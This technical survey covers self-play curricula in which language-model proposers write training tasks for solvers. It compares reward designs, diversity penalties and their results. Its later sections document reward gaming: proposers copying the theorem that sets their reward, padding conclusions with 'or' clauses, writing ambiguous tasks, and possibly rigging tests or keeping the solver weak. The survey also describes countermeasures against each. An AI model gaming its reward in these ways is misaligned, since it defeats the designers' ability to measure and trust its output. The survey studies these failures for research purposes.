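### Training a copy of the solver

The most direct way to measure this improvement is to train on the proposed tasks and see what happens. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, did this with a method called SOAR. They started with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model, one as proposer and one as solver. Their reference tasks were competition mathematics problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128. The proposer never saw these problems. Each round has four steps:

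1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, divided into four groups of 64.
2. For each group, four copies of the solver train on its questions for ten steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the reference problems.
4. Every question in the group earns the same reward, and the system discards the copies.

reward = average accuracy of the four trained copies − accuracy of the solver before training

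When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the system keeps one of the copies trained on the best group as the new solver. The proposer then has to find questions that help this stronger solver.

The reference problems resemble task F in the running example. Unlike the solve-rate rewards, SOAR creates an incentive for the proposer to move towards such tasks, because it rewards any easier question that helps the solver start to succeed on them. The coin toss C and the impossible task B should earn nothing on average, since practice on them doesn't help with the reference problems. The renamed maze E should also earn nothing once the solver has mastered D.

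However, the signal is coarse. One extra success in 64 problems raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, so the threshold for keeping a copy is less than one extra success on average. A useless question also receives the same reward as the best question in its group.

Sundaram and colleagues tested the trained proposers by having each write 128 new questions. Fresh solvers then trained on these questions and the hard problems. The table shows the percentage of unseen hard problems that the solvers solved at least once in 32 attempts. MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench are collections of mathematics problems.

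| Training material | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| With questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| With questions from SOAR, using MATH as reference | 19.1 | not tested | 9.0 |
| With questions from SOAR, using HARP as reference | not tested | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| With 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

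The second row uses the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero. One of the three proposers trained with this reward wrote questions that produced little or no progress, which lowered the average. Results from the SOAR proposers varied less. Quadrupling the attempts at each hard problem raised the MATH score only to 12.4, so extra attempts were not a good substitute.

The solvers were still weak, with the MATH score on a single attempt rising from 0.5% to 1.6%. Human-written problems also gave better results than SOAR's questions on all three tests, so SOAR makes most sense when easier problems are unavailable.

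Many of the successful questions had wrong answers. A stronger model, Claude, judged 36.5% of the SOAR proposers' answers correct, compared with 55.5% for the proposers rewarded for difficulty. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a solver stuck on hard problems, the structure of a question matters more than the correctness of its answer. But the SOAR questions were also far more varied, with Vendi scores of 32 to 35 compared with 11, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of wrong answers.

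SOAR's main drawback is the amount of compute it needs. Each round involves 16 short training runs, or 3,200 over the maximum of 200 rounds. One experiment with a small model used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours.

### Estimating the improvement from gradients

*CompassPlay*, published in September 2026, replaces these training runs with an estimate. The estimate uses the solver's loss, which is high when the solver assigns a low probability to a correct solution. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each of the solver's parameters, or internal numbers, changed slightly. Training on a task moves the parameters against that task's gradient.

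Let θ be the solver's parameters, L_ref its average loss on the reference solutions, and g the gradient for a proposed task. A training step of size η on the task changes the parameters to θ − ηg. For a small step, the reference loss falls by

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

Here g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss, and the dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of η. Learning the task should help with the reference tasks if the inner product is positive and hurt if it is negative.

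The inner product also grows with the length of g. Suppose the solver has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3, while a task with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of only 1, even though most of the first task's update is orthogonal to the reference. A proposer could therefore increase its reward by writing tasks with longer gradients. Xiao and colleagues point out that repairs spanning several files produce long gradients whether or not they are useful.

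Both papers remove the effect of length by using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

reward = (g · g_ref) ÷ (length of g × length of g_ref)

This gives 0.6 for the gradient (3, 4) and 1 for (1, 0). The cosine no longer estimates the size of the improvement, because a step of the same η on the first task would reduce the reference loss more. The case for the cosine is mainly practical. In single runs of *CompassPlay*, it reached 58.31% on coding and 48.13% on mathematics late in training, compared with 55.99% and 45.16% for the inner product. But the inner product had scored higher on mathematics for most of the run. Xiao and colleagues found that the cosine scored one percentage point higher, or five problems in a test of 500.

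*CompassPlay* calculates the gradients from imitating verified solutions, although the solver learns by reinforcement learning. Using reinforcement-learning gradients on both sides instead took 161 GPU-hours rather than 93 and gave lower accuracy, again in single runs.

The alignment reward applies only to tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Task F therefore earns nothing, as under the older rewards. SOAR can reward the tasks leading up to F because its reference set consists of unsolved problems and it measures the effect of ten training steps, whereas the gradient describes only one small step.

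### Results in coding and mathematics

The main experiment kept Absolute Zero's programming tasks and changed only the proposer's reward. A 7-billion-parameter coding model was both proposer and solver. The reference set, which never appeared in the proposer's instructions, was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on three coding tests and five mathematics tests over the last quarter of training.

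| Method | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.63 | 40.54 | – |
| Only the solver's objective (one run) | 55.01 | 48.03 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's reward (three runs) | 56.91 | 47.72 | 71 |
| Gradient alignment (three runs) | 58.41 | 50.37 | 95 |

Gradient alignment beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on coding and almost 2.7 on mathematics. Judging by the variation between runs, the coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, but the mathematics gain is only 1.5 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

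The solver-only run had no proposer reward, though its tasks still changed because the proposer and solver shared one model. It scored 48.03 on mathematics, slightly above the 47.72 with Absolute Zero's older reward, so that reward did not help there. On coding, the older reward raised the score by about 1.9 points. A single run is a weak baseline, but it suggests that most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training the solver.

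The reference problems make the mathematics result harder to interpret. *CompassPlay* calls mathematics "out-of-domain" because the solver practised only on programs, but the proposer's reward favoured programs whose gradients resembled those of mathematics problems. Absolute Zero's reward did not use this information. Training the solver directly on the 32 reference problems might have produced some of the same gain with little compute, but none of the compared runs did this.

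Calculating the gradients also lengthened each training step from 163 to 222 seconds. After 40 GPU-hours, gradient alignment trailed Absolute Zero's reward on both coding and mathematics. After 69 GPU-hours, it led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. Much of its final advantage therefore came with extra computation.

The same study ran its own version of SOAR for 20 rounds. This took 109 GPU-hours and left the model with 42.15% accuracy on coding and 33.16% on mathematics, worse than before training. The compute figure is informative because the 256 questions in each round received only two to four different reward values. The accuracy is weaker evidence about SOAR itself, because the study ran it only once, for a tenth of the original maximum number of rounds, and changed five parts of the method to fit a different training system.

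Xiao and colleagues had used gradient alignment for software repair three months earlier. They compared it with rewards based on the solve rate, using a 9-billion-parameter model that repaired 42.6% of the bugs in a standard test before training:

| Proposer's reward | Bugs repaired after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 − p | 47.4% |
| 1 − 2\|p − 0.5\| | 48.2% |
| Bell curve centred on intermediate difficulty | 48.8% |
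| Gradient alignment | 50.4% |
| Gradient alignment × difficulty | 50.6% |

The lead over the best solve-rate reward is only eight of the 500 test problems. The system also summarized the solver's past mistakes and used the summaries to guide the proposer. Removing them lowered the score by 4.2 points, more than replacing the reward with any of the alternatives did.

Adding a difficulty term barely helped. Xiao and colleagues explain that trivial and impossible tasks already score low because their gradients are close to zero. This explanation holds when every attempt at a task gets the same score. Otherwise, the cosine ignores the gradient's length, so a task that the solver almost always solves can score highly if its very short gradient points in the right direction.

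### How the proposer learned to copy

*CompassPlay* also tested gradient alignment on theorem proving, in a setup that made cheating easy. It adapted the Lean training loop of Bailey and colleagues and used their 3,323 target theorems. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the original theorem, so the system needed no human-written proofs.

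The proposer could therefore see the theorem that determined its reward. A copy of that theorem has nearly the same proof and gradient, so the cosine is close to 1. Copies could earn this reward as long as the solver still failed some attempts to prove them.

The researchers counted a new theorem as a near-copy if its token overlap with the original exceeded 0.8. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) that two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies, which are real examples of task E. With a reward of 1 − p, the share had fallen below 1% by round 40. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% of the eligible theorems written under the alignment reward were identical to the original after the researchers standardised names and spacing.

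The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − token overlap)

A near-copy with a cosine of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.95 now earns 0.05, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.35. From round 60 to round 150, near-copies stayed below 0.5% of eligible theorems.

The factor can overrate the novelty of a renamed copy, because changing names also changes tokens. At round 40, 1.5% of the theorems exceeded the overlap limit of 0.8 as written, but 4.5% had an overlap of at least 0.9 after the researchers standardised the names. Another flaw is that an exact copy earns zero, which is more than a new theorem with a negative cosine earns.

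With the novelty factor, the solver had proved 2,031 of the target theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It had already reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, using 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, or 40% fewer. Progress had become slow by then, so the final lead of just 21 theorems represents many rounds of training. Each method ran only once, and the reduction in GPU-hours could be considerably different in another run.

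The results below come from removing one part of the reward at a time. Each gain is how many more target theorems the solver proved than with the difficulty reward, averaged over rounds 15 to 115.

| Reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so being different from the original is not enough to make a theorem useful. Surprisingly, rewarding the cosine alone did no worse than the difficulty reward, even though most of the theorems it produced were copies. The solver attempted every unproved target theorem in each round, which may have limited the harm from these copies. These gains are small enough that they could be due to chance.

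### What a reference set costs

A reference set adds outside data to a curriculum that was supposed to do without it. *CompassPlay* needed 32 problems with worked solutions, and Xiao and colleagues used 100 software tasks with tests. SOAR used 359 hard problems from MATH or 714 from HARP, all with known answers. These sets are small compared with most training sets, but Absolute Zero and R-Zero used no human-written problems.

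Very small reference sets give unreliable gradient directions. Xiao and colleagues estimated the reference gradient twice from separate attempts at the same tasks. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.34 with 20 tasks, 0.61 with 100 and 0.74 with 200. The final repair rates were 49.2%, 50.4% and 50.6%, respectively. The gradient also goes out of date as the solver changes. Calculating it once and keeping it for all three rounds lowered the repair rate by 1.4 points.

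The extra computation depends on how much existing work the system can reuse. Xiao and colleagues already had the solver attempt each proposed task to check it, so scoring the gradients added only 1.3 hours to a round of about 15 hours. *GradAlign* (2026), which uses the same idea to choose from a fixed set of problems, needed about 65% more computation than training without selection.

The reference also narrows what the solver practises. A task that teaches a valuable but unrelated skill has a cosine near zero, so the proposer gets little reward for setting it. If the reference is a poor match for the intended use, the reward favours the wrong tasks. *GradAlign* gives the example of using a general-knowledge test to choose training problems and then testing the model on competition mathematics. The theorem-proving version of *CompassPlay* uses no outside proofs, but its reference is always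 something the solver can already prove, which may not be the best guide to what it should learn next.

In SOAR, questions from the proposer that used HARP as its reference also helped on OlympiadBench, raising the score from 6.9% to 11.1%. The proposer that used MATH beat the difficulty reward by five points on MATH, but this advantage did not carry over to OlympiadBench, where it scored 9.0% against the difficulty reward's 9.1%.

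## Keeping tasks varied

*CompassPlay* needed a novelty factor because its proposer could copy the theorem in its instructions. Proposers with nothing to copy also repeat themselves. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, divided mathematics into 128 topic clusters and counted the questions in each. A model with 4 billion parameters covered 89 clusters before training and 65 after training as R-Zero's proposer. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

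### Why training narrows the range

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. If the proposer writes the maze D and earns a good reward, its next batch will contain more tasks like D. The renamed maze E earns as much as D, because a difficulty reward depends only on the solve rate. Changing the names in a task that worked is therefore a safer way to earn a reward than inventing a new task. R-Zero trains its proposer while the solver stays fixed, so without a penalty for repetition, later copies of a task would earn as much as the first.

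Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, use a standard formula that shows where this leads. Many systems subtract a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for moving away from the untrained proposer. The best possible proposer under this objective writes task x with probability

q(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here π₀(x) is the task's probability before training, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.01, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a task's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A few training steps move the probabilities towards this optimum but don't get close to it. D and E have the same reward, so the formula doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, and it doesn't favour a wider range of tasks.

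The narrowing can happen quickly. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of it took place between R-Zero's first and second rounds. They warn that a remedy introduced later may come too late.

### What word counts miss

R-Zero penalises repetition by grouping similar questions within a batch, using BLEU, which compares the short word sequences in two texts. It then lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If 40 of 100 questions fall into one group, each of them loses 0.4.

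The penalty fails when BLEU puts questions of the same kind into different groups. In *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round questions by the mathematics they required. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample, and BLEU had split the largest type into 22 groups. If one type fills 44% of a batch, the penalty for each of its questions should be 0.44, but if BLEU spreads those questions evenly over 22 groups, the penalty for each is only 0.02.

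Changing only the story can cause such a split. One generated question is how many ways 10 houses in a row can be painted with 3 colours if neighbours must differ. In another, a mayor assigns 10 colours to 20 numbered houses under the same rule. The answer to both is k(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹, where k is the number of colours and n is the number of houses.

Longer questions can also inflate word-based measures of variety. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again as question length increased steeply. Longer texts contain more different word pairs. R-Zero's questions also became harder over this period. The researchers attribute the added difficulty to length rather than deeper reasoning, but their only evidence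 is that difficulty and length rose together.

The R-Few system puts up to five randomly chosen human-written examples into the proposer's instructions. Sometimes it includes none, which leaves the proposer as free as in R-Zero. The solver also trains on the human examples. With this guidance, question length and word variety stayed steady.

The examples came from a collection of 232,000. Using 5% of it, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 over nine tests, compared with 55.1 using 1% and 53.7 for R-Zero. These amounts of data are modest by the field's standards, but even 1% is about 2,300 examples. The solver practised on them directly, so better variety can't fully explain the higher scores. Examples from one subject mostly improved results in that subject, and Mishra points out that the examples pull the proposer towards topics that people chose.

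The proposer's own best tasks can also serve as examples. In Heng, Jiang and colleagues' *EVE* (2026), the tasks are programs that edit images, and the solver must match each edited image to the settings that produced it. The system starts with four example programs, adds new ones of suitable difficulty, and shows the proposer a random selection. It still uses BLEU to remove near-copies, though renaming variables can hide them from BLEU.

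### R-Diverse

Li, He and colleagues reported in *R-Diverse* (February 2026) that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose, both within and across rounds. They had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. It classified 71% of the questions as duplicates at first and 84% by the end.

They identify two causes. R-Zero compares only the questions in the current batch, so the proposer can return to an old favourite without any penalty. It also compares wording, when what matters for training is the skill a question exercises. R-Diverse addresses both by comparing solution procedures and remembering past rounds:

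1. A code-writing model turns each question into a short Python function that solves it. The numbers in the question become inputs, and the instructions forbid descriptive names such as "apple".
2. A second model converts the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs.
3. The system compares the embedding with those of the other questions in the batch and with a memory of questions from earlier rounds.

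A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits therefore looks much like one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles. The similarity to past questions determines the memory penalty:

memory penalty = ½ × max(0, closest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

Suppose a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match in memory and 0.35 to the memory as a whole. The penalty is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25, which is half of this system's maximum difficulty reward of 0.5. The first term penalizes near-copies of a single earlier question, while the second penalizes questions that differ from each earlier one but fall in an area that already has many questions. As in R-Zero, a further penalty applies to repetition within the batch, but it compares solution code instead of wording.

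Constantly changing the questions could make the solver forget what it has learned, so 30% of its training questions come from the memory.

With R-Diverse, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests rose in every round, from 42.58 before training to 48.98 after the first round and 52.59 after the fifth. R-Zero had passed its peak by the fourth round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. With 8 billion parameters, R-Diverse reached 56.46 and R-Zero peaked at 54.69. The questions stayed about equally difficult despite the penalties, since the solver from the previous round always answered between 47% and 51% of the new ones correctly.

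GPT-4o still classed 53% of R-Diverse's questions as duplicates in the last round, down from 59%. This is probably an overestimate, because GPT-4o was told to choose "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two questions that used the same technique as duplicates.

Removing parts of the system from the 4B model gave these results:

| Version of R-Diverse | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.59 |
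| Without the memory penalty and replay | 49.62 |
| Without the memory penalty | 49.88 |
| Without the closest-match term | 50.60 |
| Without the average-similarity term | 50.64 |
| Without replaying old questions | 51.18 |
| Without comparing solution procedures | 50.50 |
| Without turning questions into code | 50.79 |

Remembering past rounds mattered most, and comparing solutions instead of wording added about two points. Small differences in this table may be due to chance, because scores on individual tests varied a lot. Between the third and fourth rounds, the score on one competition test rose from 6.25 to 16.04. That adds 1.4 points to the seven-test average, which rose by only 0.95 between those rounds.

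Comparing code also has limits. The instructions tell the code-writing model to guess what a flawed question was meant to ask, so the flawed question can yield an ordinary program. Two questions that need different insights may also look alike if a program can solve both by trying one number after another. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit subjects that are hard to express as code.

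### Rewarding unfamiliar topics

Prism, the system built by Mishra, rewards questions from neglected areas of mathematics instead of comparing them one by one. The 128 topic clusters come from embeddings of about 12,500 existing competition problems, so the method does use some outside data. Prism counts how often the proposer has recently visited each cluster and carries the counts over from round to round. The reward is

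reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × exp(−n ÷ n̄))

where n is the count for the question's cluster and n̄ is the average count. A question in an unvisited cluster has its difficulty score multiplied by 6. The multiplier is about 2.8 for a cluster with an average count and 1.03 for one with five times the average. The difficulty score is highest at an agreement rate of 0.75 and zero outside the range from 0.5 to 0.9.

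Prism's questions covered 107 clusters, and the ten largest clusters held 42% of the questions, compared with 80% for R-Zero. This shows that the proposer responded to the reward, but it is weak evidence of variety in general, because the same clusters were used to define the reward and measure the result. Different kinds of questions may fall into one cluster, and the clusters can't represent topics missing from the original problems.

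Accuracy on a test of 500 problems was 79.6% with R-Zero and 81.0% with Prism, a difference of seven problems. The coverage reward alone gave 80.5%, and the rest of the gain came from combining it with restarting the proposer from the latest solver in each round. Raising the weight of the coverage bonus from 5 to 8 lowered accuracy to 78.8%, which Mishra attributes to the proposer starting to produce questions on obscure topics at the expense of good questions. However, lowering the weight to 1 gave 78.3%, less than with no bonus, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.8 points, so the best weight is uncertain.

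*OCNR* (2026) trains a detector on the solver's internal representations of problems it has already practised, and penalises the proposer for new problems whose representations look too similar. This could catch repetition that neither wording nor topic reveals. It could also penalise problems that are actually different, because the solver may represent two problems in the same way if it hasn't yet learned to tell them apart.

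### Changing how the proposer writes

Dineen and colleagues restrict the proposer's vocabulary, rather than changing its reward or examples as the methods above do. Their method, vocabulary dropout, bans a random 15% or 25% of tokens in each batch, apart from those needed for formatting. A banned token has a probability of zero, so the proposer can't use it however much reward it would bring. Because the banned tokens change with every batch, the proposer can't settle on one phrase or a fixed substitute for it.

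Several measures suggest that the questions themselves became more varied, not just their wording, which a proposer can change by replacing a banned word with a synonym. By the Vendi score, the questions covered about 15 more distinct kinds than R-Zero's did. Epiplexity, an estimate of how much learnable structure a model can find in the questions, was about 35% higher. The proposer's reward is a poor substitute for these measures. In one set of tasks that Liu and colleagues studied, the reward rose from −0.78 to −0.48 between the first two rounds, while epiplexity barely changed, from 75,700 to 76,700 bits.

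Banning 25% of tokens raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8 over three runs. The 4B model gained one point with a 15% ban and lost almost two with a 25% ban, perhaps because a smaller model has fewer ways to express the same thing. The method also lowered scores by 1.4 points when an 8B proposer wrote questions for a 4B solver.

Some of the 8B gain may come from questions of more suitable difficulty rather than from greater variety. Most of R-Zero's questions had become too easy, and only 510 of its final batch of about 8,000 had a suitable agreement rate, compared with 1,408 under vocabulary dropout. To test the questions separately, the researchers kept those whose answers a stronger model confirmed, then trained a new 4B solver on each set. The solver averaged 41.3 when trained on the dropout questions and 38.2 when trained on R-Zero's.

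Part of the extra variety from vocabulary dropout came from bad questions. Among questions of suitable difficulty, a language model judged 91% of R-Zero's to be well posed but only 79% of those written with dropout. The dropout questions had a Vendi score 7.5 higher than R-Zero's when only well-posed questions were counted, and 2.8 higher when only those that also had correct answers were counted.

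In Deng and colleagues' Direct Self-Evolving Optimization (DEO), the proposer is a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It writes 2,000 questions and then suggests up to five successive rewrites of each. The solver attempts every rewrite, which is scored mainly on how much the solver's answers disagree. A rewrite that scores higher than the current question always replaces it, and one that scores lower by Δ replaces it with probability exp(−Δ ÷ β). Accepting some lower-scoring rewrites lets the search move away from a question that small changes can't improve.

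The proposer never trains, so it can't become narrower from round to round, but it keeps any narrowness it started with. It can also repeat questions from earlier rounds, because DEO keeps no record of them and its BLEU penalty applies only within a batch.

After three rounds, DEO scored 47.6 with the 4B model and 53.6 with the 8B model, compared with 45.9 and 52.9 for R-Zero. DEO also took 52–61% less time. The rewrites helped by raising the share of questions with a suitable agreement rate from 51% to 69% in the 4B runs. Without the rewrites, the scores were 45.7 and 51.8. A designer can also use a proposer whose parameters are inaccessible. Replacing the 4B proposer with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the 4B solver's score to 49.6.

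### How much the methods add

The following averages all come from experiments that started with the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Method | What it changes | Before training | R-Zero | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | Penalises similar solution code, including from past rounds | 42.6 | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| R-Few, 5% | Gives human examples to the proposer and solver | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
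| Prism | Rewards neglected topics | 40.3 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% | Bans random tokens | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| DEO | Rewrites questions without training a proposer | 43.6 | 45.9 | 47.6 |

The untrained model's score ranges from 30.1 to 43.6 across the studies because they used different tests and grading methods. This range is much larger than any method's lead over R-Zero, so the table can't show which method is best.

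Li, Huang and colleagues ran several methods side by side for five rounds and took the best round of each. R-Zero rose from a starting score of 46.17 to 49.10, OCNR to 49.57 and R-Diverse to 49.82. R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero was 0.7 points instead of the original 3.5. With a 3B model from a different family, R-Diverse led by 0.4 points and OCNR trailed slightly. However, taking the best round hides any later decline, which these methods are mainly meant to prevent.

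Their own system, R-Quest, scored 51.64. It has the untrained model compare each question with eight others from the same batch, and the question loses its reward if any of them is the same type of problem. A question has a 43% chance of keeping its reward if 10% of the batch is of its type, and a 6% chance if 30% is. Over ten rounds, R-Quest rose to 51.9, while R-Zero fell to 34.6, far below the untrained model.

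R-Quest also rejects invalid questions, such as those with missing or contradictory conditions. The solver learns to recognise them from examples labelled by a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and is trained on some of these examples again in every round. R-Zero had no such labelled examples, but this training alone raised R-Quest's starting score by only 0.9 points.

### What novelty cannot fix

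A varied set of questions can still contain many invalid ones. Li, Huang and colleagues found that the share of valid questions from R-Zero's proposer fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. After the agreement filter, which was supposed to remove unreliable questions, only 27.6% were valid. They trained one solver on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the other. None of the repetition measures would have found this problem, because two questions can be invalid in different ways.

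Rewarding novelty alone encourages nonsense, since a meaningless question resembles nothing in memory. R-Diverse subtracts a repetition penalty from a difficulty reward, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For example, a sound question with an ideal agreement rate has a difficulty reward of 0.5. If it loses 0.3 for repetition within the batch and 0.25 for similarity to past questions, its total reward is −0.05. A garbled question to which the solver gives ten different answers has a difficulty reward of 0.1, but it may incur no penalty and would then rank higher. Prism and R-Quest instead multiply the novelty and difficulty scores, so a question with no difficulty reward gets no reward at all, however unusual it is.

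A task may be useless even if it is valid, solvable and unusual. For example, a solver can learn only the odds from a new guessing game. In *CompassPlay*, rewarding novelty alone led to fewer proofs than rewarding difficulty.

Some repetition is also useful, because a solver learning the maze D needs to see it or a similar maze many times. A memory of past tasks records that the solver has practised D but not whether it has mastered it. R-Diverse penalises its proposer for repeating old questions but gives the solver some of them again. Without that replay, its average was 1.4 points lower.

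## Detecting and preventing proposer reward gaming

A proposer games its reward when it earns more without making its tasks more useful to the solver. A rising reward looks the same whether or not the tasks have become more useful, so a designer has to compare it with a measure that doesn't affect the proposer's score, such as the solver's progress on a separate set of target problems.

### Forms of gaming

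| Form | How it raises the reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial complexity | Extra clauses or conditions make the solver fail more often without exercising a useful skill | Observed in theorem proving |
| Ambiguity | A flawed task splits the solver's answers, so it looks moderately difficult | Flawed tasks observed to multiply in Python and mathematics |
| Suiting the checker | The task exploits the way the system calculates the reward | Copying observed in theorem proving; padded hints and rigged tests only argued |
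| Keeping the solver weak | A weaker solver fails more often, which raises a reward such as 1 − p | Only argued |

The evidence on ambiguity is indirect. Without a gate, the proposers studied by Pu and colleagues filled the training pool with programs with no fixed output. The share of valid questions from R-Zero's proposer roughly halved over five rounds. The reward may have encouraged both problems, but difficult questions are also harder to write correctly.

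A proposer has the most room to game a checker when it writes part of it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the model that inserts a bug also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their results, so it could in principle report failures that never happened. The system therefore runs the tests before and after the bug is inserted. Enough tests must pass on the original software, and enough of those must then fail. The system also restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the change to that file was unnecessary and the system rejects the bug. A rejected bug earns the proposer −1, while a valid bug that the solver always or never fixes earns −0.8.

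*G-Zero* (2026) penalizes long hints to prevent another form of reward gaming. Its proposer writes a question and a hint, and gets a higher reward the further the hint shifts the solver's response. A long hint might shift the response just by being long, so the proposer loses a fixed amount of reward for every 100 units of length beyond 200. *G-Zero* bases this penalty on what a proposer might learn to do, rather than on measured behavior. *CompassPlay*, by contrast, observed its proposer copying the theorem that determined its reward.

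When one model is both proposer and solver, training the proposer also changes the solver, which raises the worry that the proposer will learn to keep the solver weak. Standard methods give little direct incentive for this. They calculate a task's reward before the solver trains on it and use that reward only to change how the model writes tasks, so the proposer earns nothing for failures the task causes later. Training the proposer could still weaken the solver as a side effect. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained one model in both roles and had successive versions answer questions from an early version. The solve rate rose from 55% to 85%, so sharing parameters did not keep this solver weak.

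### Self-Guided Self-Play

The clearest evidence of artificial complexity comes from Bailey and colleagues, who published their Self-Guided Self-Play method in April 2026. To study how self-play scales with more computation, they tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed Lean theorems in a very long run. An earlier method, *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), also had one model write and prove its own theorems, but it started from theorems the solver had already proved, while Self-Guided Self-Play starts from unproved ones.

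Three copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters take different roles:

- The solver tries to prove the targets and the new theorems.
- The proposer, which the researchers call the conjecturer, sees an unproved target and writes a simpler theorem that should help with it.
- The guide reads both theorems and scores the new one for relevance and clarity.

Training updates the solver and the proposer separately and never changes the guide. At first the guide gave its scores in the right format only 55% of the time. Fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini raised this to over 99%.

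The proposer's reward is a product:

reward = difficulty score × guide score

The difficulty score is 1 − p. It is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the 30% with the highest solve rates in that round. The guide score is

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance is scored from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises that its proof doesn't need. A theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 automatically gets a guide score of zero.

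Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in four of eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4 and finds no complexity or redundancy. The theorem's reward is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. A theorem that the solver proves only once in eight attempts has a higher difficulty score, 0.875, but earns nothing if its conclusion is a long list of unrelated alternatives. Copying the target is also a poor strategy here, because the solver has never proved it and would probably fail on the copy too.

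The main Self-Guided Self-Play run went through all the targets more than 230 times and generated over 6 billion tokens. Bailey and colleagues compared it with plain reinforcement learning, in which the solver practised only on the targets. They fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far in each run to estimate where that share would level off. Self-Guided Self-Play passed the baseline's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated limit was 7% higher. It overtook STP after about a million attempts.

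After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts at each. The comparison is useful but uneven, because the smaller model had by then made up to 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes.

The solver also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never proved. That comparison favours the new method, because the researchers chose targets that the baseline had already failed to prove and gave the baseline half as many attempts. A second baseline run might have proved some of them.

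### What happened without the guide

When the researchers removed the guide score and rewarded difficulty alone, the "or" statements described earlier grew to more than 80% of the proposer's theorems, and its conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those in the targets. With the guide score, both the share of "or" statements and the length of conclusions stayed close to those of the targets.

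This form may have earned such high rewards because a statement such as "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true. Adding alternatives can therefore turn a false statement into a provable one, while the solver still has to find a part it can prove. This gives the proposer an easy way to reach a solve rate that is rewarded without finding a mathematically useful theorem.

The version without the guide gave the solver far more solvable theorems to train on than the version with it, but the solver proved fewer targets. A designer who looked only at the supply of training tasks would have thought the version without the guide was doing better. The surplus of solvable theorems appeared only after about 4 million attempts, roughly halfway through the main run, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

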